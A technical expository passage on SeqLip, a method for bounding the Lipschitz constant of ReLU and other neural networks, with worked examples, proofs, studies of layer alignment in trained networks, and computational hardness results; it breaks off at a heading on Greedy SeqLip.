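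In the matrix inside each norm, the entry in row i and column j measures how much of the j-th output direction of layer k, after masking, lies along the i-th input direction of layer k+1. This value is scaled by the corresponding singular values, or by their square roots for inner layers. The top-left entry contains the alignment of the two leading directions. The other entries involve weaker directions, which also contribute to the norm. Poor alignment of the leading directions therefore lowers the bound much less when a layer's second singular value is close to its first.

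### Why the result lies between the two other bounds

Exact SeqLip is never smaller than the formal global Lipschitz constant. For any set of masks, the norm of the full product is at most the product of the factor norms, and each factor norm is at most its maximum over masks. These bounds also hold for the set of masks that gives the formal constant.

Exact SeqLip is also never larger than the product bound. The norm of each factor is at most the product of the norms of its matrices. The orthogonal matrices have norm 1, and a mask with entries between 0 and 1 has norm at most 1. The norm of S_k is its largest entry, which is ‖M_k‖ for the first and last layers and √‖M_k‖ for an inner layer. The first and last layers each appear in one factor. Each inner layer appears in two, so its square roots multiply to ‖M_k‖. Multiplying the bounds for all the factors gives ‖M_K‖ · … · ‖M_1‖.

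With only two weight matrices, there is no inner layer to split. The single factor has the same norm as M_2·D_1·M_1, so exact SeqLip equals the formal constant. Like the formal constant, it does not change when the hidden units are rescaled. In the previous section, rescaling the hidden units of one small network changed its product bound from 9.01 to 0.6, but exact SeqLip gives 0.6 for both versions.

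Exact SeqLip equals the true Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network if the rows of M_1 are linearly independent, because inputs can then give the hidden units any combination of signs, so every mask occurs. Scaman and Virmaux's NP-hardness proof uses networks of this kind, so computing exact SeqLip is also NP-hard, but approximating it within a guaranteed factor is easier. For two-layer networks with one output, Wang and colleagues give a semidefinite program whose result is between 1 and √(π/2) (about 1.25) times the formal constant. They also prove that, on these networks, the program is equivalent by duality to the variant of LipSDP that gives valid upper bounds.

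### A three-layer example

From three layers on, all four quantities can differ. Take a ReLU network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, one output and no biases:

M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 = diag(4, 1), M_3 = (1, −1).

The spectral norms are √2, 4 and √2, so the product bound is 8.

The middle matrix is diagonal, so U_2 and V_2 are identity matrices and √Σ_2 = diag(2, 1). Let a and b be the mask entries in the first hidden layer and c and d those in the second. The pair of M_1 and M_2 gives the vector (2a, b), which has a maximum length of √5 when both units are on. The pair of M_2 and M_3 gives (2c, −d), whose maximum length is also √5. Exact SeqLip is therefore √5 · √5 = 5.

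The full product with free masks is 4ac − bd. Its largest absolute value, the formal global Lipschitz constant, is 4. The product reaches this value when the upper unit of each hidden layer is on and at least one of the lower units is off.

The network itself computes 4·relu(x) − relu(x) = 3·relu(x), so its true constant is 3.

The product bound is 8 because it multiplies the middle layer's full norm of 4 by √2 on either side, without accounting for alignment. Only part of M_1's output lies along the direction that M_2 stretches by 4, and M_3 is only partly aligned with that direction. SeqLip accounts for this and lowers the bound to 5.

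The difference between 5 and 4 comes from choosing the mask for each pair separately. Within either pair, turning on the lower unit lengthens the vector from 2 to √5. But in the whole network, the path through the lower units contributes −1, which cancels part of the 4 from the upper path. Neither pair contains a complete path, so the separate searches don't account for this cancellation. SeqLip chooses masks with every unit on, and the full product with those masks is only 3.

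The last difference, between 4 and 3, is due to masks that no input produces. Without biases, the units of each layer switch together, as in the two-unit network. A bias of −1 on the lower unit of the first hidden layer would raise the true constant to 4, while SeqLip would still return 5.

### Other ways to split a layer

The square roots are a choice. One could put Σ_2 entirely into the pair with M_3, leaving none of it for the pair with M_1. In the example, the factors would then be √2 and √17, and their product √34, about 5.83. This is still an upper bound on the formal constant, but a looser one than 5. More generally, one can give one pair the power t of each singular value and the other pair the power 1−t. The square of the resulting bound is

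17 + 16ᵗ + 16^(1−t),

which is smallest at t = 1/2. The proof of the ordering works for every t between 0 and 1, because the norms of the two parts still multiply to ‖M_2‖.

The even split isn't always the best. If M_1 is (1, 0)ᵀ instead, the even split gives 2·√5, or about 4.47, while putting all of Σ_2 into the pair with M_3 gives √17, or about 4.12. The formal constant is 4. The first layer sends nothing into the lower unit, so taking the square root of the middle layer's smaller singular value doesn't help the first pair, and it makes the second pair's factor larger relative to the leading direction. Since every split gives a valid bound when the mask searches are exact, one can try several and keep the smallest.

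Rescaling hidden units can have the same effect as changing the split. In the original example, multiplying the upper weight of M_1 by 4 and dividing the upper weight of M_2 by 4 turns M_2 into the identity without changing the function, but SeqLip then returns 5.83 instead of 5. SeqLip's estimate is therefore invariant to rescaling with two layers but not with three.

An entirely one-sided split amounts to cutting the network into blocks and bounding each block separately. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) describes a similar 2019 proposal to divide a network into smaller subnetworks and combine their Lipschitz constants. LipSDP can treat all the layers in one optimization problem instead of cutting the network. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds available in polynomial time, but it scales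 poorly to the deep and wide networks used in practice.

### A bound that needs no masks

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, found another way to improve on the product bound. For ReLU, each mask can be written as D = (I + E)/2, where I is the identity and E is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. Substituting this for both masks in a three-layer network gives four terms. Where a term contains I, the matrices on either side merge into one product. Where it contains E, which has norm 1, one can cut the term and multiply the norms. The bound is the average of the four results:

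¼ · (‖M_3·M_2·M_1‖ + ‖M_3·M_2‖·‖M_1‖ + ‖M_3‖·‖M_2·M_1‖ + ‖M_3‖·‖M_2‖·‖M_1‖).

Like exact SeqLip, it lies between the formal constant and the product bound, but it requires only matrix products and spectral norms. In the three-layer example it equals (3 + √34 + √34 + 8)/4, about 5.67, which is looser than SeqLip's 5.

The averaged formula can also give a tighter bound than SeqLip. Take M_1 = (1, 0)ᵀ, the identity for M_2, and M_3 = (0, 1). With no biases, the first unit's value never reaches the output, so the network is constant. SeqLip still returns 1, the same as the product bound, because it accounts only for mismatches between adjacent layers. Here the mismatch is between M_1 and M_3, and the identity stretches all directions equally, so neither adjacent pair has one. The averaged formula gives 3/4. Combettes and Pesquet also prove that if no weight is negative, ‖M_3·M_2·M_1‖ is an upper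 bound, which here gives the correct answer of 0.

They measured how far other estimates fall below the product bound on 1,000 random ReLU networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. The maximum over free masks averaged 45% of the product bound and was as low as 24%. The averaged formula gave 67% on average. For each network, exact SeqLip must lie between the maximum over free masks and the product bound.

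### Which networks SeqLip covers

SeqLip applies only to networks whose Jacobian is a product of alternating weight matrices and diagonal masks. Fully connected networks have this form, and so do convolutional networks without branches, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication. Average pooling is also linear, so it can be merged with a neighbouring weight matrix, as can trained batch normalization. Max-pooling doesn't fit the formula as written, because its Jacobian selects one entry from each window and isn't diagonal.

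SeqLip splits a product of layer Jacobians into pairs, so it can't be applied directly to a residual block x + φ(x), whose Jacobian is the sum of the identity and the Jacobian of φ. If φ is sequential, one can still apply exact SeqLip to φ and then add 1 for the skip connection, as AutoLip does.

Carrying x through the ReLU layer as relu(x) − relu(−x) also makes the block sequential, but it loosens the bound. For any nonzero x, exactly one of the two units is on, but free masks allow both to be on, which gives a slope of 2 instead of 1. Sbihi and colleagues show that this error can occur even in a method that matches masks to inputs. They write x − 1 as relu(x − 1) − relu(1 − x). At x = 1 both units receive zero, so their upper-bound formulation accepts the mask with both on and returns 2.

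Some activation functions, such as MaxMin, act on several units at once. MaxMin sorts pairs of numbers, so its Jacobian swaps coordinates instead of scaling them. The derivation of SeqLip would still work if one searched over the possible swaps instead of masks. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* rewrites the sorting operation as a small residual ReLU network so that ordinary LipSDP can be applied to such networks.

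### Slopes outside the range from 0 to 1

For activation functions that act on each unit separately, the mask entries must cover every slope the function can have. The interval from 0 to 1 contains all the slopes of ReLU, tanh, softplus, sigmoid and, with the usual parameter values, leaky ReLU and ELU. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) uses the same free masks for smooth functions such as ELU and softplus.

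A narrower interval can give a smaller upper bound on the maximum stretching that is still valid. For sigmoid, each activation layer multiplies the SeqLip bound by 1/4, just as it does the product bound. Latorre and colleagues also narrow the interval separately for each unit when the inputs come from a limited region, such as a small ball around an image. If a ReLU unit is on throughout the region, its mask entry is fixed at 1. Using such intervals in SeqLip would give an upper bound for that region only.

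GELU and Swish (also called SiLU) need a wider interval. Luo and colleagues show that the slope g of each function satisfies g(−x) = 1 − g(x), so if g rises above 1 at some x, it falls below 0 by the same amount at −x. The last column of the table applies these ranges to the two-unit network with M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and M_2 = (1, −1), for which exact SeqLip is the largest possible difference between two slopes.

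| Activation function | Smallest slope | Largest slope | Exact SeqLip for the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU with parameter 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sigmoid | 0 (approached) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Swish (SiLU) | −0.0998 | 1.0998 | 1.200 |
| GELU | −0.1289 | 1.1289 | 1.258 |

If mask entries are limited to the interval from 0 to 1, SeqLip can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant of a GELU network. One example is the network GELU(x + √2) − GELU(x − √2). At x = 0, the first unit has GELU's largest slope, 1.1289, and the second has its smallest, −0.1289. The second unit is subtracted, so the network's slope is about 1.258, but SeqLip with masks between 0 and 1 returns 1. Multiplying that result by GELU's Lipschitz constant gives 1.1289, which is still too small because it accounts for slopes above 1 but not for negative ones. A negative mask entry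 reverses the sign of a term, so two terms that would otherwise partly cancel can add up.

An activation function can still have negative slopes after rescaling. Combettes and Pesquet multiply Swish by 10/11, which keeps its slopes at or below 1, but the smallest slope is about −0.09, so the mask entries must range from −0.09 to 1.

The rest of the method still works with the correct interval. The norm is still a convex function of each mask entry, so an exact search only has to try the two ends of the interval, which are −0.1289 and 1.1289 for GELU. The mask's norm can now be as large as 1.1289, so the upper end of the ordering becomes the product bound multiplied by 1.1289 once for each activation layer.

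## How much misaligned singular vectors can lower the bound

Scaman and Virmaux proved a theorem that limits exact SeqLip using two properties of each pair of neighbouring layers. One is the alignment, the largest inner product of the leading directions u_k and v_(k+1) that a mask between them can produce:

a_k = max over σ_k of |⟨v_(k+1), diag(σ_k)·u_k⟩|.

The other property is the singular-value ratio r_k, the second singular value of layer k divided by the first. It is 0 for a matrix of rank one and 1 for a matrix with two equally strong directions. When the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

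exact SeqLip ≤ product bound · F_1 · … · F_(K−1), where

F_k² = (1 − r_k − r_(k+1)) · a_k² + r_k + r_(k+1) + r_k·r_(k+1).

If both ratios are 0, F_k equals the alignment. The alignment is 1/2 in the two-unit network from the first section, so the theorem gives 1, the same value as SeqLip.

The terms with r_k and r_(k+1) account for signals that travel along weaker directions. Suppose two inner layers share the same two strong directions, with singular values 1 and 0.96, but the stronger direction in one layer is the weaker in the other. Their leading vectors can then have an alignment of 0. With every unit on, the pair still reaches √0.96, or 98%, of its full stretch, because each layer's second direction is almost as strong as its first.

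### The proof

For a fixed mask, let B = V_(k+1)ᵀ · D_k · U_k, which has norm at most 1. SeqLip's factor for the pair is the norm of S_(k+1)·B·S_k. Dividing S_k and S_(k+1) by their largest entries makes each begin with 1. Let q_k be the square of the second entry of the rescaled S_k. For an inner layer, S_k contains square roots of singular values, so q_k = r_k. For the first and last layers, q_k = r_k², which is no larger than r_k.

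Now cut the matrix into four blocks by separating its first row and first column from the rest.

1. The top-left entry is c = ⟨v_(k+1), D_k·u_k⟩, and c² is at most a_k².
2. The first row of B lists the components of D_k·v_(k+1) along the output directions of layer k, so its squared length is at most 1. Without the top-left entry at most 1 − c² remains, and S_k scales this by at most q_k. The rest of the first row therefore has squared length at most q_k·(1 − c²).
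3. By the same argument, the rest of the first column has squared length at most q_(k+1)·(1 − c²).
4. The remaining block has squared norm at most q_k·q_(k+1).

The four bounds add up to (1 − q_k − q_(k+1))·c² + q_k + q_(k+1) + q_k·q_(k+1), which already has the form of the theorem.

Scaman and Virmaux derive the same sum, but one step is wrong as printed. They put the first row and first column into one matrix and the remaining block into another, and bound the squared spectral norm of the original matrix by the sum of the two squared spectral norms. The 2×2 matrix of ones, whose squared norm is 4, is a counterexample. Setting its bottom-right entry to 0 gives a matrix with squared norm 2.618, and the deleted entry contributes 1, so the claimed upper bound is 3.618, which is less than 4. The matrix of ones multiplied by 1/2 can occur as B, up to the signs of its entries. If both layers'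 singular directions lie at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes and the mask switches off one of two units, every entry of B is 1/2 in absolute value.

A different inequality repairs the step. If an input x is split into its first coordinate and the rest, the first coordinate of the output is at most the top-left entry times the length of the first part, plus the length of the remaining row times the length of the second part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖x‖ times the square root of the sum of the two squared block norms. The same argument bounds the length of the remaining output coordinates using the other two block norms. Squaring and adding the two bounds shows that the squared norm of the matrix is at most the sum of all four squared block norms, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the 2×2 matrix of block norms. For the matrix of ones, this sum is 4, which is the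 correct squared norm. The general sum is the one computed above, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

Two substitutions remain. Raising q_k to r_k is safe because it never lowers the sum. Raising c² to its maximum a_k² is safe only when r_k + r_(k+1) is at most 1, because above 1 the coefficient of c² is negative. The printed proof doesn't treat that case separately, but the theorem still holds because F_k² is then at least 1 + r_k·r_(k+1), and no factor can exceed the full stretch of its two layers.

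### Random directions save a factor of π

How small is the alignment likely to be? For two unit vectors u and v, the best mask keeps all the positive products u_i·v_i and deletes the negative ones, or does the reverse, whichever leaves the larger total. The difference between the two totals is the ordinary inner product in absolute value, and together they make the sum of all |u_i·v_i|. The larger total is therefore

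a = ½ · (Σ_i |u_i·v_i| + |⟨u, v⟩|).

The sum in this formula is at most 1, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. If c now stands for the overlap |⟨u, v⟩| without a mask, the alignment lies between c and (1 + c)/2. When the leading vectors are perpendicular, the alignment is therefore at most 1/2, and SeqLip lowers the bound for that pair of layers by at least a factor of 2 if the singular-value ratios are negligible.

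Scaman and Virmaux proved that the alignment of independent random directions tends to 1/π as the layer gets wider. Dividing n independent standard normal numbers by the length of the vector they form, which is close to √n, gives a random unit vector. A standard normal number has an average absolute value of √(2/π), so each |u_i·v_i| averages about 2/(πn), and the n of them add up to about 2/π. The inner product shrinks towards 0, so the positive terms and the negative terms each make up about half of this total, which is 1/π, or about 0.318.

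If every r_k is negligible, each activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of π. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers between them, so its bound falls by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. The reduction is somewhat smaller at moderate widths. With 100 units, the inner product of two random directions is typically 0.08, so the alignment is about 0.36 and four activation layers lower the bound by a factor of about 60.

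Random vectors typically give an alignment of 1/π, but it can be as low as 0 when the leading vectors use different hidden units. Scaman and Virmaux therefore overstate the case when they call the random setting "the best improvement one can hope for".

### What the second singular value costs

To test the ideal case, Scaman and Virmaux built networks with 100 neurons per layer and weight matrices U·diag(λ)·Vᵀ, where U and V are random orthogonal matrices. The largest singular value was 1 and all the others equalled a chosen number r. The product bound of such a network is 1 at any depth, so SeqLip's value is also its ratio to the product bound. They plotted this value against the number of layers, and it stayed close to the theoretical limit when r was small.

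The saving in these networks also has an upper limit. With three or more layers, every pair includes at least one inner layer. If every unit is on, the first row or first column of the pair's matrix has length at least √r, so exact SeqLip can't save more than a factor of 1/√r per pair. In wide layers, the alignment of 1/π also limits the saving per pair to a factor of π. The table compares this upper limit with the saving that the theorem guarantees when all the ratios equal r and the alignment is 1/π.

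| r | F_k | Guaranteed saving per pair | Ceiling per pair | Guaranteed saving, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.85 | 3.14 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | none | 1.41 | none |

A second singular value one tenth as large as the first reduces the guaranteed saving for five layers from a factor of 97 to a factor of 12. Beyond r ≈ 0.41, the theorem's limit is higher than the product bound and adds no information, since exact SeqLip never exceeds the product bound. This is true even when the alignment is 0, because F_k² is then 2r + r², which reaches 1 at r = √2 − 1.

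The proof allows the smaller value r² for the first and last layers, which improves the guarantee a little. At r = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction in the bound for five layers rises from a factor of 12 to a factor of 17. For two-layer networks, the guarantee extends to r ≈ 0.64.

A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out a large saving, because the theorem treats all the weaker directions as being as strong as the second. For example, if M_1 = diag(1, 1, 0, 0) and M_2 = diag(0, 0, 1, 1), both ratios and the product bound are 1, but no mask can move a signal from the first two units to the last two, so SeqLip returns 0. When r is large, the saving depends on how all the strong directions of the two layers align.

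### Do trained layers resemble random ones?

Scaman and Virmaux warn that the singular vectors of different layers in realistic networks are not independent and that the ratios may not be small. Luo and colleagues make the same point about independence in their review. Even an untrained network doesn't meet the ideal conditions, because although its layers are independent, the largest singular values of a wide Gaussian weight matrix are very close together, so r is near 1.

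Training can also align the layers. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, studied single-output networks without activation functions, trained to classify linearly separable data into two classes. They proved that under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), each weight matrix divided by its Frobenius norm approaches a rank-one matrix, and |⟨v_(k+1), u_k⟩| approaches 1 for every pair of adjacent layers. They also proved a version of this result for gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps.

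The reason is that gradient flow leaves the difference

M_(k+1)ᵀ·M_(k+1) − M_k·M_kᵀ

unchanged. The eigenvectors of M_(k+1)ᵀ·M_(k+1) are the input directions of layer k+1, and those of M_k·M_kᵀ are the output directions of layer k. To keep reducing the loss, the weights must grow without limit, until the fixed difference is negligible beside the two matrices. Their leading eigenvectors then nearly coincide. Ji and Telgarsky's bound shows how growth produces alignment:

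⟨v_(k+1), u_k⟩² ≥ 1 − C / ‖M_(k+1)‖²,

where C depends only on the initial weights. If C is 3 and the layer's spectral norm has reached 10, the squared overlap is at least 0.97.

Ratios near 0 would let SeqLip lower the bound substantially, but an alignment near 1 leaves it no room to do so. The norm of the whole linear network divided by the product bound tends to 1, so the product bound becomes exact in the limit.

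Ji and Telgarsky also trained AlexNet, with its ReLUs and pooling layers, on CIFAR-10. In the three dense layers, the ratio of spectral norm to Frobenius norm was far above the minimum possible for matrices of that shape. They interpreted this as a weaker form of the same phenomenon. The result is evidence that singular values concentrate, which favours SeqLip, but it doesn't show whether the singular vectors of neighbouring layers align.

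In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) measured the match directly in ReLU networks. Lee trained 512 networks with five layers and 256 units per hidden layer to add numbers modulo 113, using the optimizer AdamW with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The weights started as scaled random orthogonal matrices, which stretch all directions equally, so SeqLip can't initially improve on the product bound.

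Lee recorded the overlap |⟨u_k, v_(k+1)⟩| for the three pairs of consecutive layers from layer 2 to layer 5. By step 10,000, each pair's average overlap was between 0.38 and 0.45, so its average alignment with the best mask was between 0.38 and 0.73. Late in training, the overlap averaged about 0.96 over the three pairs. A pair with that overlap has an alignment of at least 0.96, so exact SeqLip can lower its part of the bound by at most 4%.

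The singular-value ratios were unfavourable too. Late in training, the first singular value of each of these layers was only 3% to 4% larger than the second, so r was about 0.96 or 0.97. If two layers share directions of nearly equal strength but in a different order, the overlap of their leading vectors can be low. Lee therefore also compared the five strongest directions as a group. In the AdamW networks, the groups overlapped almost completely, with scores of 0.98 to 1.00.

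Singular vectors aligned only partly in a second set of 512 networks, trained with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step. At step 40,000 the overlap was 0.35 between layers 3 and 4 and 0.54 between layers 4 and 5. Between layers 2 and 3 it stayed at 0.04 to 0.06 throughout training, the level expected of unrelated vectors, and the five strongest directions of these two layers were also unrelated. Exact SeqLip might therefore lower the bound for this pair, but the theorem can't guarantee it when the ratios are this close to 1.

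Lee explains both outcomes with the same matrix difference that Ji and Telgarsky used, extended to include the biases. Weight decay shrinks this difference at every step, which moves the layers toward alignment. ReLU adds to it whenever one unit is on and another is off for the same training example. So the layers align where the units in the strongest directions switch on and off together. The strongest output directions of layer 2 include many units that are off for some examples.

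Larger networks with ordinary training settings show much less alignment. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked singular vectors in the image classifier VGG-16, an image generator, a speech recognizer and a Transformer language model. The strongest directions became weakly aligned soon after training began, and this alignment then became more diffuse. Stronger weight decay lowered the matrices' effective rank, which measures how evenly the singular values are spread, but only the Transformer with the most weight decay showed tight alignment.

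Weak alignment favours a large reduction in the bound. The largest singular values in these networks also grew disproportionately, which would favour a large reduction too if the largest grew faster than the second largest. But rank can fall without this happening. In Lee's AdamW networks, the average stable rank, a related measure, fell to 6 or 7 while the two largest singular values stayed almost equal.

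The thesis also compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained to memorize random ones. In a fully connected network trained on true labels, the middle layers stayed aligned even without weight decay, but with random labels the alignment appeared and then vanished. VGG-16 and the speech model showed a weaker version of this pattern. The misalignment under random labels should help SeqLip lower the bound, but random labels also gave the middle layers a higher effective rank, which tends to make the reduction smaller.

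According to the thesis, directly comparing singular vectors may be misleading when there are activation functions between the layers. For SeqLip, the limits derived above partly resolve this problem. An overlap near 1 rules out a large reduction in the bound under any mask, but if the overlap is near 0, the alignment can still be anywhere up to about 1/2.

Training choices other than weight decay can also affect alignment. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) compared the singular vectors of each layer's weights with those of the representations, the activations the network computes from data. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, alignment was negligible under standard training, but it became substantial early in training with a high temperature in the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the weights of neighbouring layers align in the same way, SeqLip would lower the bound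 by less for networks trained at a high temperature.

Some findings about alignment concern matrices other than the neighbouring weight matrices that SeqLip compares. *Residual Alignment* (2024) reports that the leading singular vectors of different residual blocks' Jacobians align during training, but SeqLip doesn't apply directly to networks with skip connections. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in long products of masked random layers, the singular values spread apart exponentially with depth, and that strong enough separation forces the singular vectors of the partial products to align. Neighbouring weight matrices can remain independent while this happens, so the result doesn't reduce how much SeqLip can lower the bound.

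No single alignment value describes trained networks. The ideal case also needs a small r, which the one set of networks above with measured ratios did not have. On the ten-layer convolutional network that Scaman and Virmaux trained to recognize digits, the Greedy SeqLip estimate was 5.4 times lower than the product bound. That is a factor of about 1.2 per activation layer, compared with π in the ideal case.

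## Searching for the worst mask exactly, by gradient ascent and with truncated matrices

The savings in the previous section depend on finding the worst mask for every pair of neighbouring layers. For layers k and k+1, the task is to

maximize ‖A · diag(σ) · B‖ over all masks σ with entries between 0 and 1,

where A = S_(k+1)·V_(k+1)ᵀ and B = U_k·S_k. If n hidden units lie between the two layers, A has n columns, B has n rows, and the product is a sum with one term per unit:

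A · diag(σ) · B = σ_1·a_1·b_1ᵀ + … + σ_n·a_n·b_nᵀ.

Here a_i is the i-th column of A and b_iᵀ is the i-th row of B. The mask sets how much of each unit's term enters the sum. Some terms reinforce each other and others cancel, so the worst mask usually leaves some units out.

### Why zeros and ones are enough

The matrix depends linearly on σ, so the triangle inequality makes its norm a convex function of the whole mask. If N(σ) is the norm, then for any two masks σ and τ and any t between 0 and 1,

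N(t·σ + (1−t)·τ) ≤ t·N(σ) + (1−t)·N(τ).

As the first section explained, one can move a mask's fractional entries to 0 or 1 without lowering the norm, so checking every mask of zeros and ones finds the true maximum.

Scaman and Virmaux propose this exhaustive search for ReLU, but it works for any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1.

### The cost of checking every mask

Scaman and Virmaux use the exhaustive search only for layers of up to 20 units, which already requires about a million spectral norms.

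Wang and colleagues timed a similar search on two-layer networks with one output, measuring input changes by their largest coordinate instead of their Euclidean length. With 16 hidden units, the search took 4.8 seconds. If the time doubles with each added unit, 20 units would take over a minute, 30 units about 22 hours, and 40 units two and a half years. With 256 units, the search exceeded their 20-hour limit, while a semidefinite relaxation of the same problem took 71 seconds.

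Even small convolutional networks are far beyond this range. In the digit classifiers that Scaman and Virmaux trained, the first convolution turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into 32 channels of 12 by 12 values, which gives 4,608 hidden units and about 10¹³⁸⁷ masks.

### The NP-hardness theorem

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked for every such network could also be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and decades of search have found no such algorithm for any of them. Their proof converts each instance of one of these problems, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, into a network.

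1. The quadratic problem is to maximize (h_1ᵀσ)² + … + (h_mᵀσ)² over vectors σ with n entries between 0 and 1, where the given vectors h_1, …, h_m span the whole n-dimensional space.
2. Build a network with m inputs and n hidden ReLU units, without biases. The columns of M_1 are h_1, …, h_m, and M_2 is a row of n ones, so the network adds up its hidden units.
3. For any mask, M_2·diag(σ)·M_1 is the row (h_1ᵀσ, …, h_mᵀσ). Its squared length is the quadratic function from step 1.
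4. Because the columns of M_1 span the space, its rows are linearly independent. As noted earlier, every mask then occurs, so the largest norm over all masks is L(f) itself.

The square of L(f), which exact SeqLip also finds here, is thus the answer to the quadratic problem.

Wang and colleagues point out that this quadratic problem includes Max-Cut, which divides a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Let σ_i be 0 or 1 depending on the group of vertex i. An edge between i and j then contributes (σ_i − σ_j)², which is 1 if the edge is cut and 0 otherwise. One vertex can be fixed in group 0, because swapping the two groups doesn't change the cut.

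For a triangle, this leaves two free vertices and the function (σ_1 − σ_2)² + σ_1² + σ_2². The corresponding network is

f(x) = relu(x_1 + x_2) + relu(−x_1 + x_3).

The network built from a triangle has Lipschitz constant √2, because splitting the triangle's vertices into two groups cuts at most two of its three edges. Similarly, a connected graph with 101 vertices gives a network with 100 hidden units whose Lipschitz constant is the square root of the number of edges in the graph's largest cut.

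### What the theorem implies for a given network

Unless P = NP, NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast and exact on every network, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is difficult. If a two-layer network has no negative weights, for instance, the terms never cancel and the worst mask has every unit on. If A and B both have rank one, you only need to add up the positive and negative terms separately, as in the formula for the alignment. Jordan and Dimakis proved strong hardness results for ReLU networks and presented an exact algorithm in the same paper. In a published review, one NeurIPS 2018 reviewer found the hardness theorem less interesting than SeqLip because the theorem is a worst-case analysis.

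The theorem also limits how an answer can be checked. Finding a mask with norm 5 proves that the maximum is at least 5, and checking this takes only one norm computation. But unless NP = coNP, some networks have no short proof that every mask has norm at most 5. Certification needs a proof of this upper bound, which a search for masks with large norms doesn't supply.

### Networks with few inputs

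Most of the 2ⁿ masks can be skipped when a two-layer network has few inputs and one output. Suppose the output weights are all 1 and w_i holds the input weights of unit i. As the mask varies over the cube, the vectors σ_1·w_1 + … + σ_n·w_n fill a zonotope, and the maximum norm is the distance from the origin to its farthest point. That point is a vertex, and each vertex comes from a mask that keeps exactly the units with w_iᵀx > 0 for some direction x. The n hyperplanes w_iᵀx = 0 divide the input space into regions, so the search only needs to check one mask per region.

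With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines through the origin, and n lines divide the plane into at most 2n sectors. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) gives the general formula for d inputs, and the table evaluates it for 100 hidden units. The same count applies to exact SeqLip when the output weights differ, because one can multiply each w_i by its output weight first.

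| Inputs | Masks to check with 100 hidden units |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 3 | 9,902 |
| 5 | 7.9 million |
| 10 | 3.8 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

The number grows roughly like n^(d−1), where d is the dimension. A better algorithm might have a running time such as g(d)·n³, in which the exponent of n does not depend on d. A problem with such an algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable, and W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that a problem is not.

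Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that computing the Lipschitz constant of two-layer ReLU networks is W[1]-hard in the input dimension. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The reduction builds a network with k+1 inputs whose Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if such a group exists and at most 8T² − 8 if not, where T = k + k(k−1)/2. For k = 10, these bounds are 24,200 and 24,192, which differ by only 0.03%, so the proof does not rule out an estimate accurate to within 1%.

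That reduction needs output weights of both signs. In August 2026, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved W[1]-hardness when every output weight is 1, as in the 2018 proof. Such networks are convex functions, so they are easy to minimize, but their steepest slope is still hard to find. In *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026), Das, Froese and colleagues independently proved the same result and extended it to other ways of measuring distance. They report that an AI agent pipeline had also found a proof for the Euclidean case. Their reduction shows that checking the vertices one by one is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems require exponential time.

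The time needed for approximation depends on the dimension in a similar way. Froese and colleagues cite a random sampling method for zonotopes whose running time contains the factor (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the permitted relative error. For an error of 10%, this factor is 441 with two inputs and about 17 trillion with ten. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that no deterministic approximation method can run in time bounded by a function of d times a fixed polynomial in 1/ε and the network's size, unless the W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

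Greater depth makes the true constant harder still. Froese and colleagues show that with three or more layers, approximating it within any factor is NP-hard. The reason is that one extra ReLU at the output turns a network into the zero function exactly when its original output is never positive, and any approximation of the constant would distinguish zero from nonzero. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that even for deep networks with a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. Its construction uses the tent function

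relu(2x) − 2·relu(2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing it with itself n times gives 2ⁿ linear pieces from layers of only two units.

Wide layers, rather than depth alone, make SeqLip's search computationally hard. A chain of tent functions has four masks per hidden layer, so SeqLip can check them all at any depth. The difficulty with deep, narrow networks is determining which masks an input can produce, which SeqLip doesn't do.

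### Greedy SeqLip: climbing towards a bad mask

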